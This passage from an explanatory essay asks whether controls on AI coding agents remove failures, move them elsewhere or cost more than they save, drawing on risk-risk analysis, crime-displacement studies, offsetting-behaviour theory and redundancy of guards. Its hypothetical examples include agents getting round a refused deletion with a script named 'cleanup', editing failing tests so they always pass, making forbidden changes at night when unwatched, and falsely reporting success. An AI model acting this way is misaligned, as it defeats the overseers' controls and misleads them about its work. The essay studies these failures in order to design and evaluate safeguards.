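# Do controls on AI agents remove failures, move them elsewhere, or cost more than they save?

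## What it means for a control to move a failure or cost more than it saves

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, with little human help between steps. A control on an agent is any rule, check, limit, sanction or training step meant to prevent a failure. Some controls do prevent it. Others change where the failure happens, what form it takes or who suffers it, but leave the total amount of failure about the same. Even a control that works perfectly isn't worth using if it takes more time and work than it saves.

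Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up an old project, and the software asks for her approval before the agent runs any command. The agent proposes to delete a folder that holds the only copy of some customer records. She reads the request and refuses, so the records survive, as the designers of the approval prompt intended.

The same afternoon could go differently. By the fortieth harmless request, she may click the button that approves everything for the rest of the session, so the delete command later runs without her reading it. Or she may refuse the command, and the agent then writes a small script that empties the folder and asks permission to run "cleanup", which she grants. Or no dangerous command comes up, but a twenty-minute job takes until evening because the agent has to wait whenever she is in a meeting. By Friday she has switched the prompts off, so after a week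 of delays she has no protection when a dangerous command does come.

### Agents and the controls people put on them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the research body Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. The system repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools and observes the result. Software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's text into actions and passes the results back. A permission prompt is part of the harness. The loop lets an agent try a different strategy when one fails, which matters for displacement because a refused command returns to the loop as one more result to work with. Such persistence is welcome when the obstacle is a missing file, but much less so when it is a control.

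In a multi-agent system, each agent can affect what the others do or know, through messages or just by reading and writing the same files. Testing every agent alone does not show whether the group is safe, because one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

The 2025 report also distinguishes a failure mode from a risk. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, such as deleting the wrong files or falsely reporting success. A risk also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it does. So a control that replaces one failure mode with another may still lower the risk if the new failure is rarer or milder. A control's target failure is the failure mode it is meant to prevent.

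Most controls on agents belong to one of six types:

- Permission prompts stop the agent and ask a person to approve a step. They depend on the person keeping up, and agents work at machine speed.
- Automated monitors read an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and block or flag what looks dangerous.
- Written rules are instructions that the model receives as text. Nothing enforces them unless another control does.
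- Sanctions attach a penalty to a breach, for example a smaller budget or exclusion from a shared system. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability, the usual deterrents for staff, have no hold on agents whose identities are transient.
- Review by another agent puts a second model in the position of checker. If both agents run on similar models they may fail on the same inputs, and Reid and colleagues describe agents that reinforce each other's errors when they should be judging independently.
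- Safety training changes the model itself before anyone deploys it, commonly by rewarding some responses and penalising others.

### Displacement and overhead

A control that stops its target failure can still cause displacement or overhead. Displacement is a rise in failure elsewhere caused by the control. Overhead is the computation, time, and human attention the control uses, plus the tasks that fail because of it. The script called "cleanup" is an example of displacement, and the lost afternoon is an example of overhead. The blanket approval is harder to classify. The control stopped working because it used up the developer's attention, and the failure did not move elsewhere.

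Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who studies regulation, uses a hospital to explain the difference between a measure's cost and its side effects. Treating one patient takes doctors and beds away from another, which is the problem of triage. Treatment can also injure the patient who receives it, which doctors call iatrogenic injury. More money would ease the triage problem, but even free and unlimited medicine would have side effects. Wiener (1998) therefore concludes in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* that cost and side effects vary independently. Immunisation saves money overall but makes some people ill, while some very expensive measures may create almost no new danger.

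A one-line rule against deleting files adds almost no work, but an agent could obey it and still overwrite the files with blank ones. A company could instead have two engineers check every command the agent runs, on a machine with no network connection. Few failures would move elsewhere, but very little work would get done.

Overhead and displacement can interact. Wiener's example is the morning shower, which takes time and hot water and also carries a risk of slipping in the tub. A person who showers faster to save time may slip more often. A developer who approves commands faster to save time runs a similar risk, and one who moves to a private account to escape the prompts has turned an overhead problem into a displacement problem. That is a reason to record the two separately. *Solar radiation modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala, Borsuk and colleagues, 2022), a study of proposals to cool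 the planet by reflecting sunlight, does this with a template that has separate columns for each policy option's costs, the new risks it creates, the reduction in the original risk, any side benefits, and the distribution of all these effects across people.

### Where a displaced failure can go

The standard classification comes from environmental and health policy. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, distinguishes the target risk, which a policy aims to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the policy itself creates. It classifies each countervailing risk by whether it is the same type of risk as the target and whether it falls on the same people. The agent examples in the table are invented, and all start from a prompt or a rule that protects one developer's files.

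| | Same people exposed | Different people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk | Risk offset. Trusting the prompt, the developer stops making backups, then loses files to a command she approved by mistake. | Risk transfer. The prompt covers only her own folders, so the agent makes space on a shared drive and deletes a colleague's files. |
| Different type of risk | Risk substitution. The agent may not delete old logs, the disk fills up, and her program crashes. | Risk transformation. The agent may not touch her local database, so it uploads the records to an outside service and exposes her customers' private data. |

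One policy can belong in several cells at once. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), Esty's review of the book, retells Graham's chapter on American fuel-economy rules. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more and burn some of the fuel the rules had saved, which is an offset. The rules also led manufacturers to build smaller cars, whose occupants are more likely to die in a crash, which is a substitution. Airbags caused a transfer. Wiener quotes American regulators, who reported in 1997 that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The airbags saved more people than they killed, but a single total of lives saved would not have shown that children bore the harm.

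A control can move a failure to a different time, as well as to a different type of risk or different people. Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* describes offenders who change the time, place, target, method or type of their crime. If a company forbids its agents to change the live database during office hours, an agent may make the same faulty change at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to notice. The delay can be much longer. Suppose a rule stops an agent from editing a shared piece of code, so the agent copies that code into each project and edits the copies. Nothing breaks at first, but when someone repairs a security hole in the original a year later, the copies still have it.

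A failure can also move into a form that nobody measures. A police patrol that drives pickpockets out of a busy square may send them to another district or into shoplifting. EUCPN (2022), the European crime prevention network, notes that the new offences may then fall outside the area or remit of the police department that ordered the patrol. The department's own figures would show a success. Similarly, an agent that is blocked from deleting a failing test may edit the test so that it always passes. An engineering team that counts deleted files would then see deletions fall to zero, even though the software is no better.

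*Practices and problems in the management of risk redistributions* (Busby and Sedmak, 2011) argues more generally that any shift of risk across categories that matter can cause trouble, even when the total stays the same, because people and organisations have adapted to the old pattern. Automation, for instance, removes human slips but brings new failure modes and leaves supervisors with less practice at handling them. A shift from frequent small harms to rare large ones takes away the chance to learn from experience. If a good monitor stops an AI agent's daily blunders, the team running the agent might lose practice at spotting the one that the monitor misses.

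Busby and Sedmak interviewed 38 regulators and consultants, mostly from offshore, maritime and rail operations. The interviewees described such shifts as a constant feature of their work, but formal codes and risk assessments mostly left them out, and people dealt with them informally. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners recognise the problem. However, the participants had volunteered and the study did not try to measure how large the shifts were, so it provides only weak evidence about how often the problem outweighs the benefit.

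### What would count against each worry

A new failure that appears after a control is introduced counts as displacement only if it would not have happened without the control. For example, if an agent falsely reports success just as often with a permission prompt as without one, those false reports are not evidence against the prompt. Wiener makes the same point about programmes that remove asbestos from buildings. Critics cite injuries to the removal workers, but those workers would have faced some danger in other jobs, so only the difference in risk is due to the programme. He suspects that some claimed tradeoffs are exaggerated, and he thinks risk regulation has almost certainly helped more than it has hurt.

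If the target failure falls and failures elsewhere stay level, the control has removed failures. Sometimes failures elsewhere fall too. When the University of Surrey installed cameras in three of its car parks, crime fell in those three and in a fourth without coverage, apparently because thieves assumed it was covered. Hamilton-Smith uses the case in *Anticipated Consequences*, a British Home Office paper, to illustrate diffusion of benefit (the opposite of displacement), in which failures also fall where nobody applied the control. With agents, the prompts on one project might show the team that its instructions are ambiguous. If the team then rewrote them for every project, deletions could fall everywhere.

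In crime prevention, diffusion is about as common as displacement. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, which included 572 checks for displacement or diffusion. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, displacement turned up in 26 per cent of these checks and diffusion in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies where sizes could be compared, displacement to nearby places tended to be smaller than the gain in the target area. The Center adds that the figures may be too low, since some offenders move to places or crimes for which no one has data.

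These numbers are evidence against the belief that failures always move, but they apply poorly to agents. The Center attributes the lack of displacement to the fact that offenders know few other places and methods, need time to learn new ones, and often find that the effort is not worth the reward. A coding agent whose command is refused may have a dozen others available and can try the next one within seconds.

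A control can be worth keeping even if it displaces a failure. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new harm is smaller than the old, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it is worse. A prompt that stops an agent from deleting records has done its job even if the agent now leaves clutter that is annoying but can be cleaned up.

Evaluators have to judge how far to search. Hamilton-Smith warns that the wider they look, the harder it is to tell a displaced crime from ordinary variation in the crime rate. Searching also costs money and delays decisions, so Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, would investigate a side effect only where the likely improvement justifies the expense. An evaluator who expects an agent to switch from deleting files to overwriting them can count overwritten files from the start.

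A control's overhead is not a problem if work gets done at the same rate with or without the control, or if the control prevents losses larger than the overhead. Waiting counts as overhead only when it delays something, and a blocked task counts as lost only if it would have succeeded. If a developer spends ten minutes of each working day answering a control's prompts, that adds up to a little over three hours a month. If the prompts prevent one loss that month that would have taken two days to repair, the developer saves time overall.

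Esty reports that American environmentalists of the 1990s saw some proposals for risk analysis as a back door to deregulation, and a list of side effects can serve as an excuse for having no controls. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener (2026), in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, answer a related charge, that the method forces a choice between one risky intervention and doing nothing. They reply that a proper analysis compares many options. With airbags, the better option was to seat children in the back and build airbags that adjust to the occupant, which reduced the danger to children while still protecting adults. Graham and Wiener call such a change a risk-superior move. For the coding agent, it might be a disposable copy of the project, in which the agent can delete anything and the developer reviews the result once, at the end. She would see far fewer prompts and her records would be safer,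 but the copy would not undo an e-mail that the agent had already sent.

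## Theories of why safety measures move risk, and why they may not

An agent that works on a disposable copy of a project can do little damage, so its developer has less reason to read its commands and may start giving it riskier tasks. Whether she ends up safer depends on how much more risk she takes. Economists have asked the same question about drivers since the 1970s. Psychologists, sociologists and criminologists have their own theories of how people respond to added safeguards.

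### Protection as a price cut

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known theory in 1975. *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) traces the idea to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970. When engineers estimated how many lives seat belts and other devices would save, they assumed that people would drive as before. Peltzman assumed instead that drivers want "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like, and accept a higher chance of dying in a crash to get it. A safer car reduces that added risk, so drivers may respond with compensating behaviour, which means taking less care because they are, or feel, better protected.

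LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, puts the trade-off in one line:

Driving intensity = safety features × accident risk

The chapter then supposes that a driver's satisfaction equals (1 − risk) × intensity. If S stands for safety features and r for risk, intensity is S × r, and the driver chooses the r that maximizes (1 − r) × S × r. That r is ½ whatever the value of S, because S scales the whole expression without moving its peak. When S is 1, he drives at an intensity of 0.5 and runs a risk of 50 per cent, which is far above any real figure but keeps the graph legible. If an engineer doubles S, the driver raises his intensity to 1 and his risk stays at 50 per cent. An engineer who expected him to keep driving at 0.5 would have predicted 25 per cent.

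That complete offset comes from the formula for satisfaction. Each unit of intensity now adds less risk, so the driver is tempted to choose more intensity and accept more risk, which economists call the substitution effect. The safer car also makes him better off, and he wants to take part of that gain as safety, which is the income effect. In this example the two effects cancel exactly. With other preferences they don't, and the change in risk depends on how much intensity rises. If S doubles, risk falls when intensity less than doubles and rises when it more than doubles.

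Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, gives a formula for recording such outcomes. The actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, where f measures how people respond. The table applies this formula to an invented driver who starts with 10 crashes per million trips and gets a car that is twice as safe.

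| Change in driving intensity | Crashes per million trips | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 4.5 | +0.1 | Safer than the engineers expected |
| None | 5 | 0 | As the engineers expected |
| Rises by 40% | 7 | −0.4 | Partial offset |
| Doubles | 10 | −1 | Complete offset |
| Rises by 140% | 12 | −1.4 | More than complete offset |

Peltzman's theory offers no obvious reason for the top row. Evans suggests one: fastening a belt may remind a driver that crashes happen.

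Later economists tried to work out which outcome to expect. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, derived the exact conditions under which people's reduced care cancels more than the whole benefit of a regulation, and found that more risk-averse people offset a larger share of the benefit. Neill (1993), in *A Theoretic Reappraisal of the Offsetting Behavior Hypothesis*, showed that the way accidents happen can guarantee that regulation lowers the accident rate, whatever the details of people's preferences.

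*The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) distinguishes devices that reduce the harm from an accident, such as airbags, from devices that make an accident less likely. In its model, people always take less care when they have the first kind, because each accident they avoid would have done less harm. The second kind can lead people to take more care or less. Better brakes may give drivers more reason to stay alert, since an alert driver can now stop in time, while rumble strips partly replace the rest breaks that a tired driver should take. Among controls on AI agents, backups are of the first kind because they reduce harm. A monitor that catches dangerous commands is of the second kind and may replace the developer's own reading of them, whereas a clear preview of what each command will change makes her reading more useful.

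Hoy and Polborn also asked when a free safety improvement could leave everyone worse off. A driver who takes less care in a safer car does so because it suits him, so his own choice can't cancel his gain. Everyone can end up worse off only if each driver's carelessness endangers the others, and that added danger outweighs the direct benefit of the improvement. Similarly, a developer who stops reading an agent's commands may be acting in her own interest while her customers' records become less safe.

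All this assumes that people notice protection and adjust to it sensibly. Evans doubts that they calculate much, or that a drunk driver speeds up to get home three minutes sooner. He expects drivers to respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes or tyres, and hardly at all to hidden beams in the doors. He also expects little response to devices that matter only once a crash has begun, because death seems so remote to drivers. That contradicts Hoy and Polborn on airbags, whose logic is sound but applies only if drivers act on a small change in a small probability. By Evans's reasoning, a developer who doesn't know that a monitor is checking an AI agent can't become less careful because of it, but a developer who has seen it prevent two failures might.

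### A fixed target for risk

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) likens the theory to a thermostat. Drivers have a target level of risk and compare it with the risk they perceive. If the road feels safer than the target, they speed up or travel more, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Their combined actions produce the year's accidents, which in turn affect how dangerous the roads feel.

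On this theory, a new safety device is like a warm day in a house with a thermostat. The heating runs less, and the average temperature stays the same. In the encyclopaedia's hypothetical example, smokers given a cigarette half as deadly would smoke twice as many. Accidents may fall or rise for a while if people misjudge a new device, but experience corrects the mistake. Only a change in the level of risk people aim for has a lasting effect. Wilde therefore preferred measures that change what people want, such as rewards for accident-free work, to what he considered technological fixes.

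Peltzman allows that changes in behaviour may completely offset a safety measure's benefit, while Wilde treats this as the general rule. Wilde's rule applies to accidents per hour on the road or per head of population. A fall in deaths per kilometre doesn't refute it, because people may be travelling further.

O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, object that risk homeostasis has no working feedback. A thermostat signals the furnace, but drivers get no signal that the national accident rate has dropped and that they should now take more chances. Wilde saw no clear trend in American road deaths per head between 1927 and 1987, but O'Neill and Williams point out that the rate fell by 26 per cent between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18 per cent afterwards. Science Serving Society adds that some rural roads have more than nine times as many deaths per mile as urban motorways.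 Most drivers surely know that junctions are dangerous, yet they can't keep the risk constant along a trip, just as a pilot can't make landing as safe as cruising.

A defender could reply that drivers keep their feeling of risk constant even if accident rates change. Evans accepts that this is possible, but nobody has a good way to measure that feeling, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim.

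The definition of the target is also a problem. According to the encyclopaedia, the target is the level of risk at which people think they get the most overall benefit from their travel, given the alternatives open to them, but a safer car changes those alternatives. If the target moves as a result, Wilde's theory becomes Peltzman's and the offset can be any size. The target stays the same only if drivers happen to have preferences like those in the textbook example, and Wilde gives no reason why they should.

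These objections do not refute Peltzman's weaker theory. Wilde's emphasis on motivation also has some support, since the encyclopaedia cites reviews in which rewards for safe work reduced accidents. It also mentions that, as a side effect of such rewards, workers stop reporting minor injuries.

### Effort follows what someone measures

Unreported injuries are an example of a general problem with rewards and penalties: people respond to the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Their opening example is teachers' pay. If a school pays for test scores, teachers may drop curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. (In their paper the "agent" is whoever does the work for someone else, the "principal".)

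Suppose a company employs a woman to review the work of its AI agents. She divides her effort between clearing the queue of approval requests, which the company counts, and hunting for subtle errors, which it can't count. Call the two amounts of effort q and e. Work tires her, and effort on one task makes the other more tiring, but she also takes some pride in both. One way to write her personal cost is:

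Cost = ½q² + ½e² + ½qe − 6q − 6e

The company pays a bonus of b for each unit of q. She adds effort to the queue until another unit would cost her as much as the bonus, and adds effort to the error hunt until another unit would cost her more than it gives her in pride:

q + ½e − 6 = b, and e + ½q − 6 = 0

Solving the two equations gives q = 4 + (4/3)b and e = 4 − (2/3)b. Without a bonus, she puts 4 units into each task. With a bonus of 3, she puts 8 into the queue and 2 into the error hunt. The company's dashboard shows that queue output has doubled but doesn't show the drop in error-hunting. A fine of 3 for every unit of queue work left undone would have the same effect, so the model covers policing as well as pay.

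Whether the company gains depends on what the two tasks are worth. If a unit of queue-clearing is worth 3 and a unit of error-hunting 8, the total value of her work falls from 44 to 40, even before the company pays the bonus. If error-hunting is worth only 4, the total rises from 28 to 32. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus by weighing the worker's effort as well as the employer's benefit. In this example, with an exact measure of queue-clearing, the best bonus equals the value of a unit of queue-clearing minus half the value of a unit of error-hunting, because each extra unit of queue-clearing displaces half a unit of error-hunting. For values of 3 and 4, the best bonus is 1. For 3 and 6 it is zero, and for 3 and 8 the company would do better to discourage queue-clearing. A noisy measure shrinks the best bonus further.

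Whether a bonus for one task raises or lowers effort on the other depends on the sign of the term ½qe. If clearing the queue made error-hunting easier, perhaps because she learned how the agents work, the term would become −½qe. A bonus of 3 would then raise the two efforts from 12 each to 16 and 14, which is a diffusion of benefit. If a worker instead doesn't care which task gets her attention, even a tiny bonus moves all of it to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use that case to explain why homeowners seldom write penalties for delay into contracts with builders. A builder rushing to avoid a penalty would skimp on courtesy and attention to detail.

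Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when good work is hard to measure, an employer can do better by banning competing activities outright, because a ban on personal phone calls, for example, is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of working hours. The ban may rule out activities worth more than the job itself if workers would spend too long on them, and that lost value is overhead. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable tasks to another, so that a strong incentive for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the unmeasurable ones.

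An AI agent earns no wages and doesn't get tired, so the model fits it only by analogy. The score that developers use to train or select agents takes the place of the bonus, and a limit on time or computation means that work on one task leaves less for the other. If the score penalizes forbidden commands and nobody checks whether the finished work is sound, the model gives a reason to expect fewer forbidden commands and worse work. But the work won't necessarily get worse, because an agent with time to spare may do both tasks well, as the reviewer does when work on one task helps with the other.

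### Safeguards that depend on one another

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for the same task, because both workers' pay would then be exposed to the risk of an unreliable measure when exposing one worker's pay would be enough. Safety planners often do the opposite and add a second guard to catch what the first one misses.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that occasional accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or even see at the time, and tightly coupled if trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In such a system, faults that are harmless alone will sometimes combine, and nobody can list the combinations in advance. A safeguard is one more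 part, with faults and connections of its own, so it can create new combinations. Suppose a monitor pauses an AI agent partway through moving records between two databases, and other agents read the half-empty table and start sending customers cancellation notices. The monitor and the agents have each done what their designers intended. The argument is much weaker for an agent that drafts a memo for someone to read the next morning, because there is plenty of time to catch a mistake.

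*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applies Perrow's theory to guards. It recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that this could increase the danger in three ways. A single error could defeat all the guards at once (a common-mode error). Each guard could rely on the others (social shirking). The organisation could also feel so well protected that it takes more risks (overcompensation), which is Peltzman's argument applied to an institution.

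To illustrate the effect of a common-mode error with invented numbers, suppose each guard misses 10 per cent of attacks. If guards fail independently, two together miss 1 per cent and three miss 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being an accomplice who can let attackers past all the others.

| Guards | Attacks that succeed, independent guards | Attacks that succeed, possible accomplices |
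|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.90% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.95% |

The second guard helps a great deal, but the third does slight harm because each new guard adds another way in. A shared blind spot is less serious. If 2 per cent of dangerous commands fool every copy of a monitoring model, extra copies stop helping once the other 98 per cent are caught, but they do no harm. They might do harm if each copy needed its own password to the records it protects, because each password could be stolen.

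Shirking can also make two guards worse than one, but only if it is severe. If one alert guard misses 10 per cent of attacks, two independent guards would each have to miss about 32 per cent before the pair did worse. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short paper that models guards as free riders, finds that each new team member reduces everyone's effort, but that the team becomes less reliable only under some conditions. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Such a simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards behave that way.

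Specialists disagreed about how far the argument reaches. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought the argument applied to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety task, because guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another's performance. Bunn's point seems right for AI agents. A developer who knows that a monitor has already passed a command will probably read it less closely, so multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent would be a mistake.

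### When the next-best route isn't worth taking

The arguments so far give reasons for risk to move. Criminologists have the most developed argument for why it may not. Ronald Clarke treated offenders as people who make rough choices between options, including giving up, each with its own rewards, effort and danger. He, David Weisburd and others rejected an older view that crime is like water under pressure, which must come out somewhere if the police block one outlet.

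A pickpocket who works a busy square might expect to steal £50 in an evening and put the effort and the danger of arrest at £30, which leaves him £20 ahead. If a police patrol raises the danger by £30, he is £10 behind. He could try the next district, where he would steal about £40, but he doesn't know the streets or the crowds there. If he puts the effort and danger there at £45, he is better off at home, and the patrol has removed the thefts. If he knew the district and put the effort and danger at £25, he would move there, because he would still be £15 ahead.

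Displacement happens only if an offender's next-best option is better than both the blocked one and stopping altogether. Weisburd's work on small clusters of crime suggests why this condition often isn't met. A drug dealer, for example, depends on a corner where buyers know to find him. Offenders who do move choose something they previously liked less, which often means fewer or smaller crimes. But they may also move to more harmful crimes, which is called malign displacement. For example, a thief who prefers pickpocketing may turn to robbery when pickpocketing is blocked.

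The argument assumes that giving up is a real option, which it may not be for an addict who needs money tonight. An AI agent could be in a similar position if its training rewarded finished tasks but not honest reports that a task was blocked. An agent can also switch commands within seconds, which may make displacement more likely still. Designers can make switching harder by removing the agent's permission to alter the folder, which blocks every method that depends on that permission, whereas a filter that blocks the delete command makes only one method harder. They can also make stopping more attractive if the agent's instructions and training treat "I was not allowed to do this" as an acceptable result.

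### A test case: does regulating AI by risk displace harm?

Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems into categories such as low risk and high risk and puts the heaviest duties on the highest. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that such rules tend to move harm rather than eliminate it. Companies, users and regulators form what he calls a complex adaptive system, in which everyone adjusts to the rules and small causes can have large and delayed effects. He concludes that harm moves, for instance from regulated to unregulated fields or from technical failures to organisational ones.

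He illustrates this with an invented regulator that demands bias audits and human oversight for AI systems used in hiring, lending or public services. Companies respond by splitting each system into a filter, a recommender and a review stage, each too minor to count as high risk. The audits examine each part separately, so they miss discrimination that comes from the way the parts work together. Human reviewers see only what the filter lets through. Small companies leave the market, and the discrimination continues in a form that is harder to find, even though the paperwork meets every requirement.

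The theories above make parts of the story plausible. Auditors who measure components and ignore the final decisions create the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, and a human reviewer who relies on the filter resembles Sagan's guard who relies on his colleagues. But Paz also assumes, without showing it, that splitting a system is cheaper than complying or giving the system up. If the law counted the whole hiring process as one system, or if splitting it made it much less accurate, some companies would comply and others would drop automated screening. Discrimination might then fall, or human recruiters might discriminate instead.

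Complexity theory can't settle whether a safety measure will reduce risk or move it elsewhere. People can adapt to a rule without restoring the old amount of harm, and if small changes can have large effects, some of those effects may be good. Paz calls displacement a predictable failure, but his premises show only that it is possible. He also says it has been observed repeatedly, but he cites no cases and measures nothing. He correctly warns that a lack of visible violations doesn't prove a lack of harm, but it doesn't prove that hidden harm exists either. His advice to monitor outcomes across the whole system is sound, partly because doing so would test his claim.

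Peltzman at least offered data, though he has since criticized his own analysis. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the 1975 study primitive and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He adds that his critics accept that people respond to protection but argue about how much. An evaluator can use these theories to predict which way risk is likely to move and under what conditions, but the value of f has to be measured.

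## How to measure removal, displacement and cost

Counting a failure before and after adding a control can give a misleading picture of whether the control works, even if the counts are accurate. Companies often add a control after a bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. The tasks, users or model may also have changed in the meantime.

Evaluators usually deal with this by tracking a comparison group that does not receive the control over the same period. But the control may affect the comparison group too. Suppose 200 coding agents share a disk and wrongly delete a total of 20 files a week. Their company gives half of them a filter that blocks the delete command. The disk keeps filling up, so the agents without the filter now do most of the clearing. Wrong deletions drop from 10 a week to 6 among the filtered agents and rise from 10 to 14 among the others.

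The company still loses 20 files a week with the filter in place. But an evaluator who looks only at the filtered agents will conclude that the filter prevents four losses a week, and one who compares the two groups afterwards will conclude that it prevents eight. If there is a diffusion of benefit instead, the comparison group also improves, so the gap between the groups understates the control's effect.

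### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists met this problem early, because a police patrol on one street can affect the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed a simple measure that needs counts from three places: the target area A, a surrounding area B into which crime might move, and a comparison area C that is far enough away to be unaffected. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the weighted displacement quotient is:

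Quotient = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The denominator measures how far crime fell in the target area (A) relative to the comparison area (C). The numerator measures the change in the surrounding area (B) in the same way. Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in A, rise from 200 to 220 in B, and stay at 1,000 in C. The numerator is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the quotient is −0.5. The 20 additional crimes in the surrounding area offset half of the 40-crime reduction in the target area.

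A quotient below −1 means the surrounding area lost more than the target area gained. A positive quotient means the benefit spread to the surrounding area, and a quotient above 1 means the surrounding area gained more than the target area did. The quotient also depends on the comparison area, C. If crimes there had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, B's rise from 200 to 220 would only have matched the general trend, and the quotient would be zero.

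The measure works only if the target failure fell. If A had risen from 100 to 110 while B rose to 220 and C stayed level, the quotient would be +2, which looks like a large diffusion of benefit even though crime rose in both places. An evaluator should therefore check that the denominator shows a fall before calculating the quotient.

*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) recommends the quotient to practitioners with little statistical training, but warns that it is descriptive and can signal displacement without establishing its absolute size. In the worked example, for instance, the apparent displacement of about 20 crimes could be due to chance, which typically makes two counts of about 200 differ by that much if crimes happen independently of one another.

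Cahill applied the quotient to five American public housing sites that the authorities were rebuilding, three in Milwaukee and two in Washington. Two concentric rings, each 1,000 feet wide, surrounded each target area. In Washington, the quotients for different rings and periods consistently pointed to diffusion. In Milwaukee they were mixed, and some indicated displacement, so an evaluator who had calculated only one could have reported either diffusion or displacement. The Washington housing authority had scattered the former residents across the city, and Cahill had no record of their new addresses. Any crime that moved with them would have fallen outside both rings.

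### Holding two lotteries

Random assignment removes most of the guesswork about what would have happened without a treatment, but an ordinary randomised trial can still mislead if the treatment also affects the comparison group. For example, the French government paid private agencies to coach young graduates who had been out of work for months, and a coached graduate might have taken a job that an uncoached one would otherwise have got. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) dealt with this problem in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* by holding two lotteries, a design called two-stage randomisation.

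The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 sets of five similar ones. Within each set, a first lottery decided which market would offer coaching to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its eligible graduates. A second lottery picked the individuals. This produced three groups: graduates with an offer, graduates without one in the same markets, and graduates in markets where nobody had an offer. The last two groups differed, on average, only in whether their rivals could get coaching, so any gap in their outcomes is an estimate of displacement.

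Eight months later, graduates who were offered coaching were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates in the same markets who weren't. But the graduates who weren't offered coaching were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than graduates in markets where nobody was offered it, so most of the apparent benefit came from the comparison group doing worse. By twelve months, the graduates who were offered coaching no longer had an advantage.

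Many graduates turned the offer down, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who accepted it. A comparison within the same markets gives 57 extra long-term jobs for every 1,000 people coached, while a comparison with the untouched markets gives 36. The same regions also had about 2,300 uncoached graduates for every 1,000 coached, and a loss of 2.1 points among them comes to 48 jobs. On these estimates, the programme led to a net loss of 12 jobs for every 1,000 graduates coached, although zero is well within the margin of error.

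The evidence for displacement is weaker than the design. The 2.1-point loss passes only a lenient statistical test, and it did not clearly grow as the share of coached graduates rose, although the theory predicts that it should. The researchers attribute this to low statistical power. Eligible graduates made up only about 19 per cent of young job seekers, so even a rise from 25 to 75 per cent coached changed the mix of competitors by less than ten points. The researchers also had no data on ineligible job seekers, who may also have lost out. But the pattern across markets supports their explanation. J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, reports that uncoached graduates lost 7.7 points where competition for jobs was fiercest.

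### Measuring spillover by distance

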